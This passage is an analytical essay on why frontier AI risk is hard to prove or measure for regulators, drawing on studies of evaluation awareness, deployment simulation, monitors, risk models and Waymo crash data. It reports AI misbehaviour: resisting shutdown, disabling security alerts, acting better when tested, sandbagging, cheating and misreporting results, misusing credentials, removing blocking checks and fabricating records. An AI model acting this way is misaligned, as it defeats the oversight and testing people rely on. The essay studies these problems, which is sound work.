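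A developer might be able to meet part of the requirement, such as proving that a kill switch works. Engineers could model a circuit that cuts the power to a computer and prove that the circuit works whatever program the computer is running. But the institute also wants proof that the AI system will never resist being turned off. It might copy itself to another computer first, or persuade the operator not to press the switch. A proof that rules out such persuasion would need a specification of improper persuasion and a model of how people respond to it. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce either, and nobody has shown how to do it for a general-purpose system.

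The Future of Life Institute writes that its tiers do not require "any re-imagining of industry governance", because companies in every other sector must provide satisfactory evidence of safety. That fairly describes premarket approval, but not Tier 3, which requires proof. The institute's better argument for requiring proof is that an AGI could deceive people, pursue its own plans and perhaps cause human extinction. If that is right, these dangers may justify a stricter standard than any reactor, aircraft or drug has had to meet. But they do not make the proof possible, and Tier 3 would effectively ban AGI until somebody produces one.

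## Why is a failure rate harder to establish for a general-purpose AI model?

A developer who can't prove that a model is safe could still try to measure or calculate how often it fails. Aircraft makers and drug companies can do this because they know roughly how people will use the product, what can go wrong and whether their trials resemble real use. They sometimes misjudge these, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Developers of frontier models know much less about all three, although for some kinds of harm they have advantages that no aircraft maker has.

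### Open-ended use

An airliner flies within known limits of speed, height and weather. A chatbot's users may ask for a recipe, a legal opinion or code to control a water pump, and its failure rate depends on the mix of requests.

Suppose 99.9% of requests to a model are routine, and it fails dangerously on one in a million of them. The other 0.1% are about drug doses, and it fails dangerously on 1 in 100 of those. The overall rate is about 1 in 90,000. If a hospital chain then signs up and dose questions rise to 1% of requests, the rate becomes about 1 in 10,000, although the model is the same. A tester who had sampled 30,000 requests from the original mix would have seen only about 30 dose questions and had a 72% chance of finding no failures.

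*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tools people connect to a model also change what it can do. Safety standards expect a company to define its product's intended use and consider foreseeable misuse. According to the paper, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems, and most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models.

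Companies can still limit a model to a particular use. A railway could offer a model that only answers questions about train times, with a filter that rejects everything else, and a failure rate for that product would be meaningful. The FDA similarly approves a drug for the use on its label. But the railway's figure would not apply to the same model when its developer sells general access to it.

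### Failures that nobody has listed

A reactor analyst can draw a fault tree because a plant has separate parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a power grid, which engineers can divide into generators, transformers and breakers. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network this way and combine the failure rates of the pieces. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

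After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly argued in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways a system may fail, but AI developers can't. A language model may also give a wrong answer that looks right, which a tester can mistakenly count as a success.

Even a familiar failure can have an unexpected cause. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications as well.

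An analyst could have listed "disables security alerts" as a hazard without foreseeing this cause. Aircraft engineers begin in much the same way. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work forwards from what an AI system can do and backwards from possible harms. The assessors then put each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. Reactor analysts can't guarantee a complete list of accidents either, but their list is fairly short because physics limits the ways a reactor can fail. They have to consider whether it will overheat or leak, but not whether it will send its operators a persuasive message.

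### Many copies of one model

Companies run many copies of the same model, all with the same faults. During the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models fixated on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to get information about it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Shared faults also weaken safeguards. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 task in 1,000, and a second model that monitors it misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses half of the agent's dangerous actions because it would have made the same mistakes, one gets through every 2,000 tasks, which is 50 times as often. Even programs written separately by different teams can share errors, and two copies of one model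 have much more in common.

Developers face the same problem when they use models to grade models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the automated evaluators in Anthropic's safety report on that model came mostly from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Because copies of a model are identical, though, a test of one copy is evidence about all of them. Cutter's polio vaccine, by contrast, was dangerous because some batches differed from the ones in the field trial. A developer can also repair every copy of a model at once. Many failures, such as bad advice about a rash, harm one user at a time, so a tester can count them much as a drug company counts side effects. The count becomes misleading when one event could make thousands of copies fail together.

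### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, whereas a smoke alarm cannot distinguish a tester's smoke from a fire's.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It would then misbehave in only 1 in 5,000 tests. Under the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A model that misbehaved in 1 in 1,000 tests would have a 5% chance of passing, but this one would have about a 55% chance. If it recognised every test, it would pass however many trials the testers ran.

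In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

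| Models | AUROC, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (three models) | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI (three models) | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google (two models) | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four models with openly available weights | 0.78 to 0.81 |

Li and colleagues built on a 2025 study in which the best of nine models scored 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts, and 0.95 on those in which an AI agent carried out a task. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of the models changed depending on which model wrote the real-use transcripts.

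These scores measure how well models sort transcripts when asked, not how often they make the same distinction unprompted or what they do next. Li and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Other researchers look for awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly US levels within months. But written reasoning can miss cases. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words. For an earlier version, Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs of suspicion in about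 29% of test transcripts, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal signals distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Developers may not be able to train this ability away, because it seems to develop along with general competence. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as it trained them to be more capable.

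### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it often behaves better when it does. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, trained two models not to take "covert actions", such as hiding relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered 26 set-ups with more than 180 environments. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

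In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Fable a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark. Adding the line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. Failures can also be hard to recognise. Fable 5.2 described some of its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, so convincingly that peralice at first suspected a bug in the automated grader.

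Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

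The likely reason is that the models often misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but other work also suggests that a model's guess about a test's purpose affects its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found that one model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety.

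A few results suggest that the problem is smaller than it looks. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing the internal signals of test awareness in two models did not increase self-preservation in either. Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Opus 4.6 and found "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models may even misbehave in tests to please researchers who seem to expect it.

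Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because they don't know whether their tests overstate or understate the failure rate. Tests may still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that in the study of warnings, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But even when a test ranks models correctly, the failure rates it produces can be far from the real ones.

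### Testing on real conversations

Developers can address some of these problems by testing a new model on requests that people have already made, whereas aircraft makers cannot replay a million past flights with a new aircraft. OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation, takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with several versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about the use of tools. In 92% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in the simulations as in real use.

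AI testing is also cheap. If a trial costs one cent, the three million trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million cost $30,000. Long tasks for AI agents cost much more, but even at $10 each, three million would cost $30 million, about the lower end of the estimated cost of a pivotal drug trial. Grading the answers may be harder than running the trials. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the three million answers, people would have 3,000 false alarms to read.

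This approach works best for common, mild failures. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had come from one model and none had contained a certain failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 430,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 230 such failures daily. For agents, OpenAI uses another model to imitate the responses of tools such as a file system, but the company admits that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal the simulation. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, so regulators would struggle to check the results.

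### Opponents who look for failures

Estimating a failure rate requires assuming that nobody is trying to cause the failure. The NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals for this reason, but an AI regulator could hardly exclude misuse, which is one of the main dangers.

Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user will probably never find one, but an attacker who runs an automated search of three million varied prompts has a 95% chance of finding one and can then publish it. The failure rate for people who copy that prompt could be close to 100%.

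Testers can also search for failures, as OpenAI does by giving AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave. According to OpenAI, the agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data. This search is similar to the mock attacks on nuclear plants. It shows how a model can fail and roughly how much effort that takes, but not how often it will fail, because that depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try.

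The model may also work against the test. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warned that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because people told it to or to improve its chances of release. Anthropic also thought its models might recognise tests more often than its researchers could detect. It is making its tests more realistic but also intends to keep other arguments for safety. Keeping them is sensible, because a model could conceal an ability even in a realistic test.

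### Releases weeks apart

Evidence about one version of a product may not apply to the next. An airliner type may stay in service for decades, but OpenAI published three documents on its models within 75 days in 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on that model, came out on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two other models, followed on 7 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

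For a hazard that would affect all users at once, 75 days without an incident shows only that it happens less than about 15 times a year, by the rule of three. Regulators can build confidence in a new aircraft type in stages, but if a new AI model came out every few weeks, they would have to keep starting over.

The new version may also respond differently to being tested. Telling Fable that it was in a benchmark made little difference until version 5.2. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

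When a new version of a model replaces the old one, the evidence from months of real use doesn't carry over. OpenAI says that evidence about one generation may not be sufficient for the next. Developers can rerun automated tests on every version for far less than it costs to repeat a drug trial, but those tests don't replace the evidence from real use. They could also keep one version unchanged for a critical use, as the FAA expects for neural networks in aircraft, but they would face the same problem when they replaced that version.

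### Harms without a precedent

Airlines and regulators have learned a great deal from crashes. But there is no record of AI systems causing the disasters that worry Hinton or Russell, so analysts have no past cases for checking an estimate of how often such disasters would happen.

The first nuclear reactors had no accident record either when regulators licensed them, and there was no way to calculate their overall risk. This is a fair reply to the claim that no regulator would approve a technology without such figures, but it doesn't show that the early reactors were safe. The engineers could also test pumps and valves separately, and put a containment structure around the core in case they were wrong.

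AI developers can learn from smaller failures before a large one happens. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new model designed for long tasks after several incidents. It turned the failures into tests and found that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. Aviation learns from incidents in much the same way, but this approach works only if large failures have smaller versions that people notice in time.

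### Who bears the burden when nobody can measure the risk?

A developer might do all the testing it can and still be unable to say whether its model would cause a disaster once in ten years or once in 10,000 years.

One view is that the regulator should refuse the model. US drug law supports this, since the FDA must refuse a drug if it has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe. The company chose to develop the product and will profit from it, so it seems fair for the company to bear the consequences of not knowing whether it is safe. If regulators approved models whose failure rates nobody could measure, developers would also have less reason to find better ways of measuring them.

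The argument is stronger for some models than for others. A model that only recommends films may do little damage even at the highest failure rate that fits the evidence, so a regulator doesn't need a precise figure. But if a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the difference between one failure in ten years and one in 10,000 years matters enormously, and a regulator who approves it is gambling that the lower rate is the true one.

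But the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because when the FDA refuses a drug for lack of evidence, the company can usually run another trial, and a safe and effective drug has a good chance of passing. If no existing method can show that any frontier model meets a numerical limit, the limit bans all frontier models, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

Supporters of a ban on some AI systems may have a good case. Jackson and colleagues point out that the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines treat some risks as intolerable enough to require prohibition instead of management. Governments argued openly for banning those weapons. Supporters of an AI ban would have to explain which systems it covers, what people would lose without them, how to stop other countries from building them and what evidence would end the ban. These questions don't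 come up when the demand is for "the same standards as other industries", because that sounds like an ordinary product rule. Tegmark was more direct when he said that AGI without safety bounds should be illegal.

Calling a rule a ban doesn't show that it is wrong, and opponents still have to explain why the public should accept a risk that nobody can measure. Some will say that better methods of measuring it are coming. If so, a regulator could refuse to allow the most dangerous uses until those methods exist, but it should tell developers what evidence it would accept. Otherwise they can't know whether further research could lead to approval.

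## What risk figures have been produced for AI systems?

Self-driving cars have the best-supported risk figures of any AI product, because they have driven more than 100 million miles on public roads and people can count their crashes. For frontier models, researchers have published forecasts of rare harmful answers, estimates of the damage from AI-assisted cyber attacks, and proposals for common safety thresholds. Most of these figures depend on expert judgement or on assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

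### Self-driving cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. At the time there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. By the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence, the cars would need

ln 20 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

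without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them sooner. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo used police-reported crashes in the same areas as the human benchmark. They found:

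- 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%);
- 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (87% to 99%);
- 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians;
- 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, and the same for motorcyclists.

This is a statistical demonstration, and a strong one for injuries. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few such crashes.

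Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars are still too rare to compare with the human death rate. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and two people had died in such crashes. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another driver then hit him. Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

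At the death rate RAND used for human drivers, they would have had about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. The cars' two deaths over that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a sixth of the human rate to five times it. With no third death, the cars would need about 580 million miles in total to support the claim that RAND calculated would take 275 million miles with no deaths.

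Waymo's own staff wrote the 2025 comparison and raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. If about a third of injury crashes go unreported, removing this adjustment would turn the 92% reduction for pedestrians into about 88%, so the adjustment doesn't explain the result. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 26. The reduction was still 90% against drivers of recent models, whose cars are newer than the average driver's.

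Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving cars, has long argued that it is too early to say whether robotaxis save lives. He also objects to judging them by average crash rates alone, because a car that is safe on average may still drive recklessly in particular situations.

Waymo recalled its software in 2024 and 2025 after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. In October 2025 US regulators opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The Austin school district reported about 20 cases, some after Waymo had updated the software. Waymo issued a recall that December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. The same month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing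 minor injuries.

Waymo's cars injured nobody when they passed the buses, so those incidents did not affect the injury figures, although every car ran the same software. The figures also reflect the roads where Waymo collected them. The company began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, so its earlier miles are poor evidence about crashes at 65 miles an hour. If later crash and insurance records show a much smaller advantage, the comparison was too favourable to Waymo.

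### A statistical certificate for neural networks

A developer without millions of miles of experience might test a neural network on altered inputs instead. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on such tests, and a regulator could require that certificate before release.

In the first stage, the regulator chooses δ, the highest failure probability it will accept, and ε, which defines how much the inputs may vary, for example through glare on a camera lens or a rephrased question. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which means accepting some deaths in exchange for mobility. They point out that the main AI laws and frameworks don't set a maximum failure probability.

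In the second stage, the developer tests whether the system meets the limit:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, record how confident the network is in the best-scoring wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and rescale them if they don't.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
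5. Repeat this for a random sample of pictures, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The network passes if the average plus the margin is no higher than δ. Anyone can challenge the certificate by repeating the test with the same δ and ε.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system and set δ at one in a billion per hour, the figure used in aviation. They divide this between glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They report no test results, so the example has no measured failure rate.

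The method could not support that limit in practice. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far the average of a sample may be from the true average. To get a margin of t with confidence C, the developer needs

n = ln(1/(1 − C)) / (2t²)

pictures. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, this is about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, which would take 73,000 years at a million a second. The zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion trials. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, and it works well enough for looser limits. A margin of 1 in 100 takes about 23,000 pictures.

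The method's reliance on a normal curve is another weakness. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, where a test on a few thousand scores provides almost no evidence about the curve's shape. In one comparison with exact results, the method estimated that a language model gave stable answers to text with typing errors 94.44% of the time, while the true figure was 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 1.7 million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

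For language models, typing errors often produce scores that don't follow a normal curve even after rescaling, which makes the certificate invalid. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. The method therefore suits a camera used for a narrow task much better than a chatbot.

### Forecasting rare answers

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting language model failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

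Testers can often measure a prompt's chance of success directly, because the model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. They then look at how this chance grows for the most dangerous prompt as the sample gets larger. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows the rule

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

where p is the chance that the most dangerous of n prompts succeeds, and C and k are numbers that fit the test data. The value of −ln p therefore shrinks by the same factor each time n increases tenfold. For example:

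| Number of prompts | Chance for the most dangerous prompt | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 7 in 100,000 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | About 3 in 10,000 | Extrapolated |

Jones and colleagues fit the rule to the ten most dangerous prompts in a test set. They tested it on four Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the forecasts covered 10,000 to 90,000. They had already generated all the prompts, so they could compare each forecast with the actual result.

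For the most dangerous prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true chance. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

These accuracy figures are unusual among risk estimates for frontier models because the researchers checked their predictions against outcomes. But the checks covered at most 90,000 prompts, and a popular service receives many millions of requests a day. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each refusal. In most experiments, the researchers measured how likely the model was to write one particular sentence or keyword, which is easier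 to measure than whether any instructions it wrote would work.

A developer could test the method further by forecasting the rate of some harmless oddity in a new model, then counting how often it appears in real use.

### Modelling AI-assisted cyber attacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, tries to estimate the damage done when people use harmful answers from AI systems. Its 2025 paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the field as "still in its infancy" and borrows methods from other safety-critical industries. Another 2025 paper from SaferAI, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies those methods to nine kinds of cyber attack.

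Each model divides an attack into stages, such as breaking into a network and stealing data. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. Total damage is the product of these four factors, so if AI raises each of them by 20%, the total roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

SaferAI shows experts an AI system's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asks how much a system with those scores would help at each stage. The experts give a range of values for each estimate. SaferAI then runs its risk model many times with different values from these ranges to produce a range for the annual damage.

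SaferAI used a panel of human experts for only one of the nine attacks, in which a gang breaks into a small or medium-sized company and demands a ransom. The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see what the others think and revise their own. For the other eight attacks, SaferAI used language models to simulate experts.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) later used SaferAI's success probabilities for the stages of the ransom attack. Multiplying them gives the attackers about an 8% chance of success. When the paper varied two of these probabilities within plausible limits, the result ranged from about 5% to 12%.

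The link between benchmark scores and real attacks is the least certain part of SaferAI's risk assessment. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's account of the project, a team member says that relying on two benchmarks is probably its main limitation. Some experts had objected that the benchmark task they saw had little to do with the attack stage they were supposed to estimate. By mid-2026 the best models were solving about 93% of Cybench, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them. SaferAI plans to add more realistic tests and data on actual incidents. A commenter doubted that dividing an attack into stages is more accurate than asking experts about the final outcome, and nobody has shown that it is.

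Using language models as experts is cheap and lets researchers update their estimates quickly. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were too positive. According to Jackson and colleagues, groups of human experts disagree about cyber risks, so agreement with one panel doesn't show that a language model is right. Researchers who use language models this way also face a kind of conflict of interest, because the models are estimating the danger from systems like themselves.

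SaferAI's results are modelled estimates, and most of the inputs involve expert judgement. People could check the results against ransom payments and insurance claims, but those records are poor. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, while one estimate of worldwide damage is about $500 billion a year, 30 times as much. A model that was wrong by a factor of five could therefore be hard to refute.

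Some risk models are useful mainly for finding the hardest step in an attack. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* considers programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data, like WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017. It concludes that the main obstacle for attackers is finding a flaw in widely used software through which a worm can spread without anyone clicking anything. If that is right, testers should watch for AI models that can find such flaws, whatever the overall probability of an attack.

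### Proposals for common thresholds

AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the wording varies so much that outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company could accept, for cyber attacks, biological weapons and AI systems that speed up AI research.

One estimate for cyber attacks covers the extra damage a model would cause if anyone could use it through a public service. The example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and whose cyber abilities were then among the strongest of any model. The calculation divides the estimated $500 billion a year in worldwide damage from cyber attacks between ten kinds of attack and applies an assumed increase from AI to each, which gives $67.9 billion in extra damage a year.

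Anterola and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and it deserves little weight as a forecast. They chose the assumptions, and the starting estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With everything else unchanged, that interval would give a result between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

They also leave out defenders' use of the same models to find and repair weaknesses. About 73% of the extra damage comes from simple attacks such as fraudulent emails, against which AI defences may work well. If those defences cancelled all of that 73%, about $18 billion of extra damage would remain.

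Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from a California law that defines a catastrophic risk partly by the property damage from a single incident. But each total covers a year of attacks, many small and a few large, so a model's total could exceed $1 billion without the model ever causing an incident of the kind the law describes.

The proposed cyber threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figure. Its lowest level applies once a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget.

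| Model | Release or announcement | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

This evidence comes from counted trials, so it is much better than the evidence for the dollar estimate, but ten attempts are very few. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, and so avoid the threshold by luck.

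They try to guard against lucky successes by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because with the type of interval they use, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A rule that required, for example, a success rate of at least 5% with 95% confidence would be harder to trigger by accident. The simulation also doesn't measure how often a model would succeed against a real company with staff watching the network.

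Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that there is no useful record of how often people attempt them or succeed, and any death toll would be hypothetical. Their description of the missing evidence is more useful to a regulator than an invented number. Anthropic has run trials of how much its models help people plan such attacks, and reported improvements of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just under its warning level of 2. The trials were small and the scores came without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

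Their third threshold is AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They chose it to reconcile two companies' rules. Anthropic's rule refers to double the usual rate of progress, which gives 12 extra months of progress after a year. OpenAI's refers to five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which also gives 12 extra months if "several" means three (3 × (5 − 1) = 12).

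Anthropic measures progress with its own version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 after 134 days. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

This figure comes from measurements, but Anterola and colleagues had to read the scores off a graph and based the earlier trend on two models. Other benchmarks might give a different result. The figure also measures how fast models are improving, which is only indirectly related to the probability that they will cause harm. It cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration, because a company might have just bought more computers.

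### Broad bands for other risks

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. For risks with neither useful test results nor a record of past cases, they use bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten in likelihood or severity.

The assessors start from a list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They describe how each hazard might lead to harm, then choose the bands using written scales and reference examples. They also record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card for the whole system.

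For example, an assessor might consider whether an AI system could access private medical records. Tests may show how often it breaks into a simulated network, but the assessor still must judge how well hospitals defend themselves and what the system would do with the records. The risk band is therefore mostly an expert judgement, even when test results inform it.

Probability bands still leave a lot of uncertainty when several steps lead to a harm. If each of four steps has a probability known only to within a factor of ten, the probability of the whole sequence can vary by a factor of 10,000. But the method requires assessors to write down how unsure they are about each step, so critics can see where the uncertainty lies.

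Bands for common harms are easy to check. If assessors expect one leak of records in 1,000 years and three happen in the first year, they were almost certainly wrong. If they expect a disaster once in 10,000 years, a decade without one is almost no evidence that they are right. A regulator could ask two teams to assess the same system separately. If their bands were far apart, at least one team would be wrong, but teams with the same blind spot could agree and both be wrong.

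### What the modellers think is missing

The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues comes partly from people who build these models, including several from SaferAI, and it openly discusses the models' weaknesses. The most basic is that there are no past AI catastrophes to check the models against, and the models are meant to help prevent the first one.

Most models also assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues doubt that assumption, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. These links are hard to model because five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related and ten form 45, with little data on any of them.

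Attackers and defenders also react to each other, sometimes within hours, but most models describe one fixed attack against one fixed defence. The models need regular updates as AI improves, and the workshop participants worried that the field doesn't have the staff or money for this.

Many of the models cover only a few of the ways AI could cause harm, so workshop participants saw the resulting totals as lower limits on the overall risk. This is a serious problem for a rule like the Future of Life Institute's Tier 2, which requires an upper limit on the risk of major harm. An estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster from three kinds of attack doesn't rule out a much larger chance from a fourth.

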